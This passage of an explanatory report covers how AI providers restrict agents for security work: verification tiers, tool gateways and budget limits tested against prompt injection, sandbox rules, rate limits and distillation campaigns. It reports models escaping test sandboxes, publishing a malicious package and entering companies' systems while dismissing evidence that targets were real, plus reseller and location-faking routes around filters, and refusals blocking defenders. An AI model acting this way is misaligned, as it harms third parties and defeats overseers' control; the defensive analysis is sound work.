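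Independent defenders have waited longer for access. OpenAI had said that Daybreak Blue users would get Astra's advanced security functions after the alpha testers. At the end of November, Blue users could use those functions only inside an organisation with Red approval, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red approval for everyone. Astra therefore refused the same requests from a freelance defender who had passed the identity check and bought a hardware key as it did from an ordinary customer, though Blue did loosen the filters on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

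Astra had other safeguards besides restricted access. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra also refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI can therefore tighten or loosen the filters depending on how it judges a customer.

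### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which will look for security flaws but passes requests for penetration testing and exploit writing to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models. Mythos handles those requests itself for vetted customers.

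Anthropic has widened access to Mythos in stages, with setbacks. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing. By early June the group had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. US export controls then interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic had restored it by early July, as HLTH (2026) reported. Anthropic first released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. Since October, anyone on a paid plan, including an individual bug hunter, has been able to apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program.

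That programme has three tiers, set out here beside OpenAI's two.

| Tier | Work it opens | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals and organisations | Individuals need an identity check and a hardware key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Authorised security assessments, controlled research into flaws | Businesses | Review of the organisation; further approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
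| Anthropic: Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check; decision usually due in two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Evidence of past work, background checks, at most 75 users; two-week target, currently overrun |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Joint review with the US government, at most 25 users; no target |

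The security firm would need Red Team Access. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an established firm can support its application with a single credential, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without one must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past year.

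Approval then covers only the firm's own systems and independent bug hunting. To test the shop's servers, the firm needs a second approval as a managed service, in which its own staff run the model and give the shop only finished results they have reviewed. A website where a shop employee could launch the agent with a click would not qualify, because Anthropic treats that as a product and currently accepts products only for defensive work.

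Anthropic has also made stolen API keys less useful. In its developer console, the two higher tiers work only with API keys turned off. Defense Access accepts only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will accept none. Under the seven-day limit, the criminals who used one company's stolen key for about three weeks could have used it for a week at most.

Some acts, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, are prohibited in every tier. Anthropic may also reject a genuine organisation. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists several possible reasons, including the risk that a government could compel access and, when a firm mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, the risk that capabilities will be passed on.

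Verified access is less developed in biology. Fable declines professional biology and drug development queries, so researchers have to use Opus models for them. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in a programme, run with the US government, that lets life scientists use Mythos. The programme is now called the Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI has a similar programme for selected institutions that have service agreements with it. OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

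### What a provider learns from verification

After these checks, a provider knows who the customer is and what the customer says it will do, so it has someone to hold responsible. A ban also becomes a more serious penalty, because a firm that loses its approval can't quickly produce another year-old company with certified testers and past clients.

The provider still doesn't know whether the shop agreed to a particular test. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it relies on their word. AWS's domain check, described earlier, ties a test to a target the customer controls, but it doesn't establish that the customer is a reputable tester. A provider that checked both the customer and the target would have much better grounds for loosening its filters than one that checked only one of them.

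A good record is also imperfect evidence of good intentions. The attacker who claimed bug bounties from two companies while extorting them had the kind of history a genuine bug hunter would cite. Some applicants may misstate their purpose without knowing it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers without telling them what their work was for.

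Above all, verifying a customer does not prevent its agents from taking unauthorised actions. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was itself running the tests, yet it did not find out for a week. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions while a trusted user, the UK AI Security Institute, was testing it. In both cases, the models' safeguards were off or reduced. Verified customers also get models with reduced safeguards, though the reduction is smaller.

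### How well restricted access has held

Anthropic's threat report covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved Fable or Mythos-class models. It was a case of illicit distillation, in which another company trains its own model on Claude's outputs. It presumably involved Fable, since Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

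This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for verification. Fable was open to the public, so its record is probably due to its filters rather than customer checks. Mythos had vetted customers, but it also had its own safeguards, and it had too few users to compare easily with Opus. Both models were also new. Mythos Preview was available for less than five months of the period, and Fable 5 for less than three, with an interruption. The report can also include only the misuse that Anthropic detected.

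Some attackers switched to less protected models. Researchers at the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up when its safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those had weaker protection. Restricting the strongest model denies attackers its extra abilities, but they can still use the next strongest one.

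A Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 provides more direct evidence. The group had previously stolen data from hotel booking and financial technology companies, and demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million after one theft. It also stole the keys from an AI vendor and carried out the attacks on about thirty AI companies described earlier. Its stated aim was to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

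An unreleased model, however, has few users and therefore few accounts to steal. A programme that admits individuals within days gives criminals many more targets, and Anthropic reports that groups already go after AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes in search of restricted models. On other companies' platforms, GTG-50020 stockpiled accounts that had passed identity checks, and it took over sessions that genuine customers had just verified. Requiring a passport will not alone keep out such a group, which is a good argument for the hardware keys and short-lived credentials.

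Verification can also fail without an attacker. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process for individual Daybreak Blue users, removed access from the accounts involved and apologised for the disruption. Affected users had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

Restricting access by location is a much cruder test than verifying customers, and Anthropic's biology cases show how people get around it. Anthropic does not serve certain countries, but researchers there reached its ordinary models by disguising their location or using reseller networks. One platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and the company banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator was back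 within days.

In another case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on stronger models limited the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged their help to be mainly clerical. But a customer of another reseller had the much stronger Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The filter did not block the request, partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

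Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. A 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases do show that location is easy to fake and that filters catch only what their designers anticipated. Anthropic saw the risk in the chikungunya work partly because it knew a military institute would carry it out, and a real identity check would reveal such facts earlier. Anthropic can now demand identity verification from an ordinary account that shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail.

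### Who gets left out

A common complaint is that these programmes favour large, well-known organisations over the small defenders who most need help. Refusals do obstruct real work. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. While dealing with the attack by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help, and they refused. It turned to an open Chinese model instead, according to Forlini. Even a two-day review would be slow for a company under attack.

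The criteria also favour people who already have a reputation. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a researcher whom Claude blocked one morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. It suggested that public work tied to an organisation, such as published research, credited vulnerability reports or conference talks, had probably made the difference, though it still defended the initial block as right. This was one case under an earlier version of the programme, but the current evidence lists include much the same things, and a talented newcomer has few of them. Forrester adds that hardware keys cost money to buy and replace, and that they may not be available in some countries. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

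Anthropic's main reply is that most defenders need the model's results rather than direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a user can steer the model towards an attack. A customer who receives only a suggested patch has much less opportunity to do that. Anthropic has therefore put Mythos into Claude Security, a service that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, and is working with security companies to build it into their products. It has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Finally, it has narrowed its filters, and expects those on Fable 5.1 to interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often than Fable 5's earlier filters did.

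This answers the complaint fairly well for a volunteer who wants to fix a program, but it does little for a penetration tester, who has to show that an attack works on a live system and needs the abilities that Anthropic withholds. Neither company accepts individuals for its offensive tier. A tester who works alone could register a business, but without an accreditation or a published flaw credited to it, the firm would need a second certified tester and would have to wait a year.

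Whether it is fair to make small firms wait for access depends on how long the restricted models stay ahead. Anthropic presented Project Glasswing as a way to give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. The case for making small firms wait is strongest during that period. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, criminals can download it without applying for access, and the restriction mainly delays testers who want to follow the rules.

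## Limiting the tools, sites and actions an agent can reach

Verification establishes who runs a security-testing agent, but an approved firm's agent can still attack the wrong server. Preventing that requires a check that examines each action and refuses any outside the job. Such a check works the same way whatever caused the bad command. But most of these checks happen after the provider has sent the tool call to the harness, so the deployer usually has to build them.

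### What a tool call has to pass

The first limit is the list of tools the harness offers the model. If the shop's tester has no email tool, it can't follow a planted instruction to email a stranger. Giving it a command line undoes much of this benefit, because it can then send email, open web pages and install other programs. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that an agent able to run code could write its own function for sending email and bypass the tool its operator supervises.

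A harness can then check the arguments, which are the inputs the model fills in when it calls a tool. It can let a page-fetching tool open only addresses on an allowlist, or let a payment tool send only small sums to known recipients.

A person must then approve some calls before they run. Approval suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as deleting a record. Kaptein and colleagues argue that approval works badly as a general safeguard. Many agents together produce more requests than people can read carefully, a hurried reviewer may approve everything, and the harm may lie in the steps that led to the request.

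The last limit is the sandbox in which the tools run. Its network rules determine which connections can leave, and they apply to all traffic from the sandbox, including traffic from a program the agent wrote, which a check on the official tools would miss. This makes the sandbox the most important of these limits for an agent with a command line.

| Layer | What it decides | Who usually enforces it | What it misses |
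|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which kinds of action the model can request | Deployer | Other uses of a general tool, such as a command line |
| Argument rules | Which targets, recipients and amounts are acceptable | Deployer | Harmful calls with acceptable arguments |
| Approval | Whether one particular action goes ahead | Deployer's staff or the user | Whatever the reviewer overlooks or never sees |
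| Sandbox and network rules | Which connections leave the machine | Deployer, or the provider if it hosts the agent | Harm to permitted destinations |
| Receiving site | Whether to answer the agent at all | The site's owner | Agents that look like ordinary visitors |

Most providers leave the sandbox to the deployer, though some build further checks into their own products. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an automatic mode with filters that block dangerous actions. But a provider that only answers requests can't tell whether the customer has set any network rules. A firm that lied about having the shop's consent could also leave its sandbox unrestricted, so these layers mostly protect an honest deployer from outsiders and from its own agent.

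### A policy for the shop's test

Suppose the shop and the security firm agree on the following rules, and the firm's harness checks every tool call against them:

- **Hosts:** `shop-web`, which runs the website, and `shop-orders`, which stores the orders. The harness refuses all others.
- **Tools:** fetch a page, submit a form, add to the report.
- **Hours:** 1 a.m. to 5 a.m.
- **Request ceiling:** 3,000 a night.
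- **Approval:** one of the firm's testers must approve every form submission, since a form may change data on the server.

At ten past two on the first night, the agent makes three calls.

1. It asks to fetch the login page from `shop-web`. The host, tool and hour are all in order and the night's count is low, so the harness runs the call.
2. It asks to fetch a status page from `shop-pay`. This address is part of the shop's domain, so AWS's ownership check would cover it, but it leads to a machine that the payment company runs. It isn't on the list, and the harness refuses.
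3. It has noticed that `shop-orders` hands out order records without asking for a password, and it asks to fetch the orders of all customers. The harness runs this call too. A single record would have proved the flaw. Instead the firm now holds a copy of every customer's order history.

The third call satisfies every rule but defeats the purpose of the test. The harness checks the parts of a call against lists and numbers, and none of those parts shows how much data the test needs. The same request might return one dummy order or a million real ones, depending on what the shop keeps at that address. Even the rule that fetching a page needs no approval assumes that fetching changes nothing on the server, and some badly built websites delete a record when a visitor opens a link.

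The firm could limit the size of each answer. That would stop this call but not many smaller ones that together collect the same data. It would also block some legitimate work, such as downloading a large program file to inspect it.

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the step it proposes next and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the proposed step breaks a rule. An ordinary tool allowlist is the special case that ignores the earlier steps. It can't distinguish an agent that emails a supplier from one that does so just after reading confidential records, though the second may be leaking them. The paper contains no experiments, and it assumes the hard part, which is that somebody can write functions that estimate these probabilities well.

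### Rules that the agent cannot edit

An agent that can run commands on the machine where its policy file is stored may be able to change the file or switch off the program that reads it. If the policy is on a separate computer, the agent would first have to break into that computer to do either.

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, built a gateway on this principle. It handles a request as follows:

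1. The user's software signs each message with a secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, a digital fingerprint of the text, the time and a number that works only once. The gateway rejects a message if the signature is wrong, the time is more than five minutes off or the number has appeared before.
2. The gateway records the sender as the session's active user. Every tool call must then cite that user's latest verified message.
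3. It checks whether the user's role permits the tool, whether the file paths, web addresses, recipients and sizes are within limits, and whether the tool has reached its rate limit. In the standard setup, it refuses any tool that the policy does not mention.
4. It returns a verdict before anything runs. It can also hold the passwords for other services and add them to a call only after approving it, so that the agent's machine never stores them.

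The signature guards against false claims of authority. A web page can contain the sentence "the owner has approved this payment", and the model may treat it as true, but the page's author cannot sign a message without a key. The gateway bases authority on which user signed the last message.

Kodathala tried eight attacks on fifteen models. The attacks came from an earlier study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks probing live agents. The fourteen models that completed the full set refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight, while Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the group, refused four. These are worst-case figures, since each attack ran five times and a single dangerous tool call counted as a failure.

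With the gateway in place, no dangerous call from any model got through. Kodathala concedes that a policy forbidding a tool will obviously block it. The result is useful because the outcome no longer depended on which model the deployer had chosen. The check took at most 0.03 milliseconds, while the model's reply took more than a second.

A second experiment tested whether the signatures add protection beyond ordinary argument rules. The full design blocked all nine attacks drawn from the same study, while argument rules alone blocked four. In the other five, an impostor asked for something the real owner was entitled to do, so a rule that ignored identity could not block the impostor without also blocking the owner. Kodathala wrote the simpler version for the comparison and did not test a rival product.

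The gateway also blocked legitimate actions. In a simulated bank, it allowed payments only to known recipients. It blocked seven tool calls that served the attacker, including payments and password changes, but it also blocked a genuine first payment to a new recipient. The share of tasks the agents completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80%. No attack had succeeded without the gateway either, because both models resisted well enough on their own, so in this test the gateway only made the agents less useful.

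A more serious weakness appeared when Kodathala connected the gateway to two existing agent programs and left their built-in command line, file and web tools switched on. The models used the built-in tools and never called the gateway. The deployer can prevent this by removing those tools, putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, or keeping all passwords on the gateway's side. The network restriction is a sandbox rule, so the gateway is most reliable when the sandbox is sound too.

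None of this would have stopped the agent from copying the shop's orders, because the user, the tool and the host were all legitimate. Kodathala lists harmful sequences of permitted calls among the problems the gateway doesn't solve.

### Limits on what adds up

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of that problem by limiting totals across calls as well as single calls. Most of the team work at Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a web browser with a built-in agent. One of their examples is an agent with permission to restart a service. A single restart is harmless, but an attacker who gets the agent to restart the service repeatedly can keep it offline.

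Before a task begins, RATION uses a language model to turn the user's request into explicit limits, such as one permitted email recipient, at most $200 per transfer or at most three emails. The model also assigns the request to a category of similar tasks. Each category has a list of tools that past tasks used, and ceilings on tool calls, calls that change data or contact outsiders, and tokens. By default, RATION sets each ceiling at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs, so about one harmless run in twenty would exceed it.

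During the task, an ordinary program with no AI in it checks each call. It blocks calls that break an explicit limit or use an unlisted tool. If a call would exceed one of the ceilings, the program holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the ceiling by half. A ceiling of 20 calls becomes 30 after the first interruption and 45 after the second. This allows an agent to finish an unusually long but legitimate job, but it also allows a misdirected agent to finish its task if it persists.

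Du and colleagues tested RATION against prompt injection on four standard sets of tasks. The figures below compare an undefended agent with one protected by RATION.

| Test set | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed during attacks | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
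| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

On DTap, the hardest set, about one attack in six still succeeded. A stricter defence that removed most tools lowered the attack success rate to 11.2%, but the agent then completed only 27.3% of its tasks while under attack. The team used GPT-4.1, an old model, for three of the four sets because they wanted a model that could do the work but against which attacks still succeeded often enough to measure.

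Most of the protection came from the explicit limits. On AgentDyn, limits on single calls cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 53.7% to 22.4%, and limits on totals cut it to 9.1%. The tool list brought it to 5.9% and the ceilings from past runs to 1.4%, though the ceilings also reduced the share of tasks completed during attacks from 63.6% to 57.3%. On the telecom tasks in DTap, the ceilings stopped no further attacks. The results therefore support writing down what the user asked for more strongly than they support comparing an agent with past runs.

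Attackers who knew how RATION worked did better, reaching a success rate of 15.7% on the telecom tasks, compared with 6.4% for fixed attacks. They mainly exploited the tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. When the team restored the genuine descriptions before each run, the rate fell to 1.2%.

In another experiment, which had no attacker, the agents looked for a web page that did not exist. Undefended agents responded unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for example by probing addresses nobody had asked them to visit. The best of the six other defences reduced this to 25%, and RATION reduced it to zero. This was a single scenario, but a tester whose target doesn't respond is in a similar position.

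For the shop, an explicit limit of one customer record per test would forbid copying all the orders, provided that each tool call specifies the number of records requested. The ceilings would probably interrupt an agent that collected the orders in a thousand small requests, but not one that took them in a single call. RATION also doesn't verify the user's request, so if the firm falsely claims permission to test a stranger's servers, the system will write a policy that allows the tests.

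### When the sandbox is open

Nearly all these layers were missing when Claude models broke into real organisations during security exercises. Anthropic has acknowledged that it relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment, which was wrong. Irregular, an outside partner, had built all the exercises involved. The four incidents took place over seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

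An open connection made the incidents possible, but the models also discounted evidence that they had reached the real internet. In the worst incident, according to Anthropic's alignment assessment, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all scanners that security companies use to examine new packages. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The repository removed the package within an hour.

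Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. To check this, Anthropic showed the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time and without the history, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

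In another replay, Anthropic tested how reliably the model followed written instructions by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when there was one further turn in between, and 40% when there were three. Without a reminder it never stopped. These replays began when the model was already close to a harmful act, so stating a clear scope at the outset might work better, and Anthropic thinks doing so would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. But a test of the shop may run for several hundred steps, and by the end the rules in the first message will be far back in the model's context.

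Newer models take harmful actions less often, but still too often to be given unrestricted network access. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sandbox that was meant to be sealed. Meta and Google have confirmed incidents of their own (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

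McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, treats the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as failures of containment and argues that long-established security practice still decides the outcome. That fits Anthropic's case well, since Anthropic itself believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because OpenAI had isolated its models and they broke out. A sandbox is software with its own flaws, and the models that most need containing are the ones that are good at finding flaws.

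Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection goes to the model, and the API keys stay outside it.
- Testers check the sandbox before every evaluation, and beforehand have the model itself try to escape under close supervision.
- They confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it.
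- The prompt states the permitted targets and actions, and phrases limits as orders ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.
- A monitor that knows the scope watches the run, alerts a person to any violation and ends the exercise.

Anthropic has also given its own test environments a filter that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs. A provider can influence a sandbox it doesn't operate by making a proper sandbox a condition of access, as the practices for partners do. These practices do not apply to customers of ordinary models such as Fable. In August, Anthropic said it was preparing similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5.

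### When a website refuses the agent

The organisation that runs a site or system can block an agent even if the provider and the deployer both allow it access, but it has to notice the agent first. When Anthropic reported the break-ins in July, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything.

Browsers send websites a short line of text, called the user-agent string, that describes the software making the request. An agent's developer can use it to disclose that a machine is doing the browsing. A dispute over this string led to the best-known court case about agents on other companies' websites.

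Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. Comet's assistant shopped there anyway, without identifying itself in the user-agent string. Amazon identified and blocked it for a time, and the two companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string.

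Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 a district court barred Perplexity's shopping assistant from Amazon's store while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The appeals court suspended the order eight days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

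On 4 August the appeals court set the order aside. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers and that the assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers exchange pictures and instructions with the user's computer but do not communicate directly with Amazon's. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals for using the assistant. The court found Amazon's evidence of harm, including security risks, weak and said that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

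The ruling covers only the meaning of "access" in two anti-hacking laws, on the facts before the court. Smith left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and whether different facts could show that Perplexity controls the assistant closely enough to be entering Amazon's computers itself. According to a footnote, Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service for users.

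Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then changed its approach. In an amended complaint of 21 September, it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that data from its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The dispute is now back with the district court.

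Amazon had begun blocking a second agent, Meta's new assistant Muse, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta had declined. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

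Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which take orders only for restaurants that agree to it. The comparison is partly fair, since a shop has to deal with the consequences when an agent orders the wrong thing or mishandles a password. But Amazon has its own agents to promote, and blocking other companies' agents also turns away customers who want help with their shopping.

For now, American website owners have a firmer right to refuse agents access than to have a court punish the agents' operators for hacking. The payment company behind the online shop could block a security firm's agent that identified itself, and a reputable firm would have reason to respect the block. A criminal's agent would not identify itself, so the payment company would have to recognise it by its behaviour.

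## Limiting how much an account can do

Sandboxes and argument checks mostly depend on the deployer. But a provider doesn't need the deployer's help to limit how much work an agent does, because it can count the requests that reach its model.

### Requests, tokens and money

Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists four caps for customers of its API, the service that takes requests from their software. Three are rates per minute, for requests, input tokens and output tokens, with a separate allowance for each model or family of models. The fourth is spending per calendar month. The caps apply to a customer's whole organisation, so ten agents in one organisation share them. For Claude Opus 5.5 they are currently:

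| Tier | Requests a minute | Input tokens a minute | Output tokens a minute | Spending a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | $500 |
| Build | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Scale | 13,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 | $200,000 |

Some older models have lower request limits, from 1,000 a minute in the Start tier to 10,000 in Scale. Even so, the limits seem to have risen a lot within the year. *Claude API Rate Limits*, an unofficial guide from Claude API Cookbook, listed about 50 requests a minute for the lowest 2026 tier and 4,000 for the highest, though it describes its numbers as illustrative.

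The request allowance refills continuously instead of resetting each minute, so Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second. A harness that exceeds the limit gets an error, usually with the number of seconds to wait. A sudden jump in traffic can also trigger an error. Once a customer reaches the spending cap, requests fail until the first of the next month unless Anthropic raises the cap. Customers can also set their own lower spending limits, which reduce what a thief can do with a stolen key.

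Agents use less of their input allowance than the size of their requests suggests. An agent resends the earlier messages with each request, but by default Anthropic doesn't count input it has cached (stored from a previous request). If 80% of the input is cached, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows 10 million in total.

Which cap matters most depends on how long the work lasts. Suppose a customer in the Start tier runs agents on Opus 5.5, each making six requests a minute and getting 1,000 output tokens per request. The request limit would allow 666 agents at once, but the output limit would allow only 66. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, according to a Chinese report on Anthropic's prices, 新智元's *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026). The 66 agents would therefore reach the $500 monthly cap in about an hour, before counting any input, while a single agent could run for nearly three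 days. The security firm's test of the shop took several hundred steps, which would not come close to any of these caps.

### How an account gets higher limits

Customers used to be able to raise their limits by depositing money. In December 2025 Classmethod's *I've summarized the concept of Claude API rate limits and spend limits* reported that a large enough deposit moved an account to the next tier, apparently at once, where Anthropic had previously imposed a wait of several days. This helped honest companies in a hurry, but it would also have let anyone with a stolen credit card raise their limits just as quickly.

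Anthropic now assigns tiers according to an organisation's usage history and account standing. New organisations may start in an Evaluation tier, which has lower limits than the standard tiers. Anthropic describes this as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. A criminal who wants a high limit therefore has to keep an account in good standing for a while, and so does a new security firm, though the firm can ask for an increase.

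### What a cap on volume misses

A rate limit restricts how much an agent does, but not which actions it takes. A single tool call can send a client's savings to a thief, and any rate limit that lets the agent work at all will allow that call. The spending cap doesn't help either, because it limits what the customer pays Anthropic, not what the agent pays other people. Only a rule in the harness on the call's arguments, or a limit at the bank, can restrict the size of a transfer.

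Break-ins also need few requests. In one intrusion from Anthropic's threat report, criminals started with one stolen developer credential and gained full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A limit of 1,000 requests a minute would have allowed them about 180,000 requests in that time.

Caps are more useful when the harm grows with the number of requests, as with spam or mass deception, but they have to be low. The dating-app studio's invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, an average of 117 a minute. One account in today's Start tier could send requests at that rate, although its spending cap might stop it. In any case, the studio used many throwaway accounts rather than one.

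### Thousands of accounts, few requests each

Illicit distillation, the copying of Claude mentioned earlier, has been the largest test of volume limits so far. Distillation is a standard technique when the original model's owner agrees, but Anthropic says that seven Chinese AI labs have done it to Claude covertly and on an industrial scale since its first disclosure in February 2026. The labs mostly sought Claude's written reasoning and its skill at coding and agent work. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy, so a successful campaign can produce a capable model for agents that Anthropic cannot restrict.

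Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, ran the biggest campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three versions of Qwen. For four of the campaigns, Anthropic gives enough detail to work out how busy the average account was.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
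| Alibaba | Peak day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | At most about 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

Even the old limit of about 50 requests a minute would have allowed each account 72,000 a day, more than 80 times what the average Alibaba account sent on the busiest day. At 1,000 a minute, an account could send 1.44 million a day, so three accounts could have sent all of Alibaba's requests that day. Moonshot's average of six is fewer than many people send in an hour, and a provider that set its request limit low enough to stop that would lose its customers.

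The spending cap is a more serious obstacle. An account that made 860 requests a day for a month on a $500 cap could spend just under two cents per request. At Opus 5.5's price, that buys fewer than 1,000 output tokens, which is not much for a company that wants long passages of reasoning. This may be one reason Alibaba needed thousands of accounts. But Anthropic does not say what plans the accounts were on, and consumer subscriptions have different limits. A few accounts may also have made most of the requests while many others were spares, which the averages would not show.

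The labs generally got their accounts from reseller networks, which either open accounts in bulk with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards or use stolen keys. Some labs hardly needed accounts of their own. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax, according to Anthropic, set up a reseller network through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges. Many of those customers were presumably doing ordinary work at an ordinary pace.

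Providers do forbid most of this. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, read the terms of 62 AI services that offer some free access. They counted outright bans and conditional restrictions together:

- 57 services restrict automated access;
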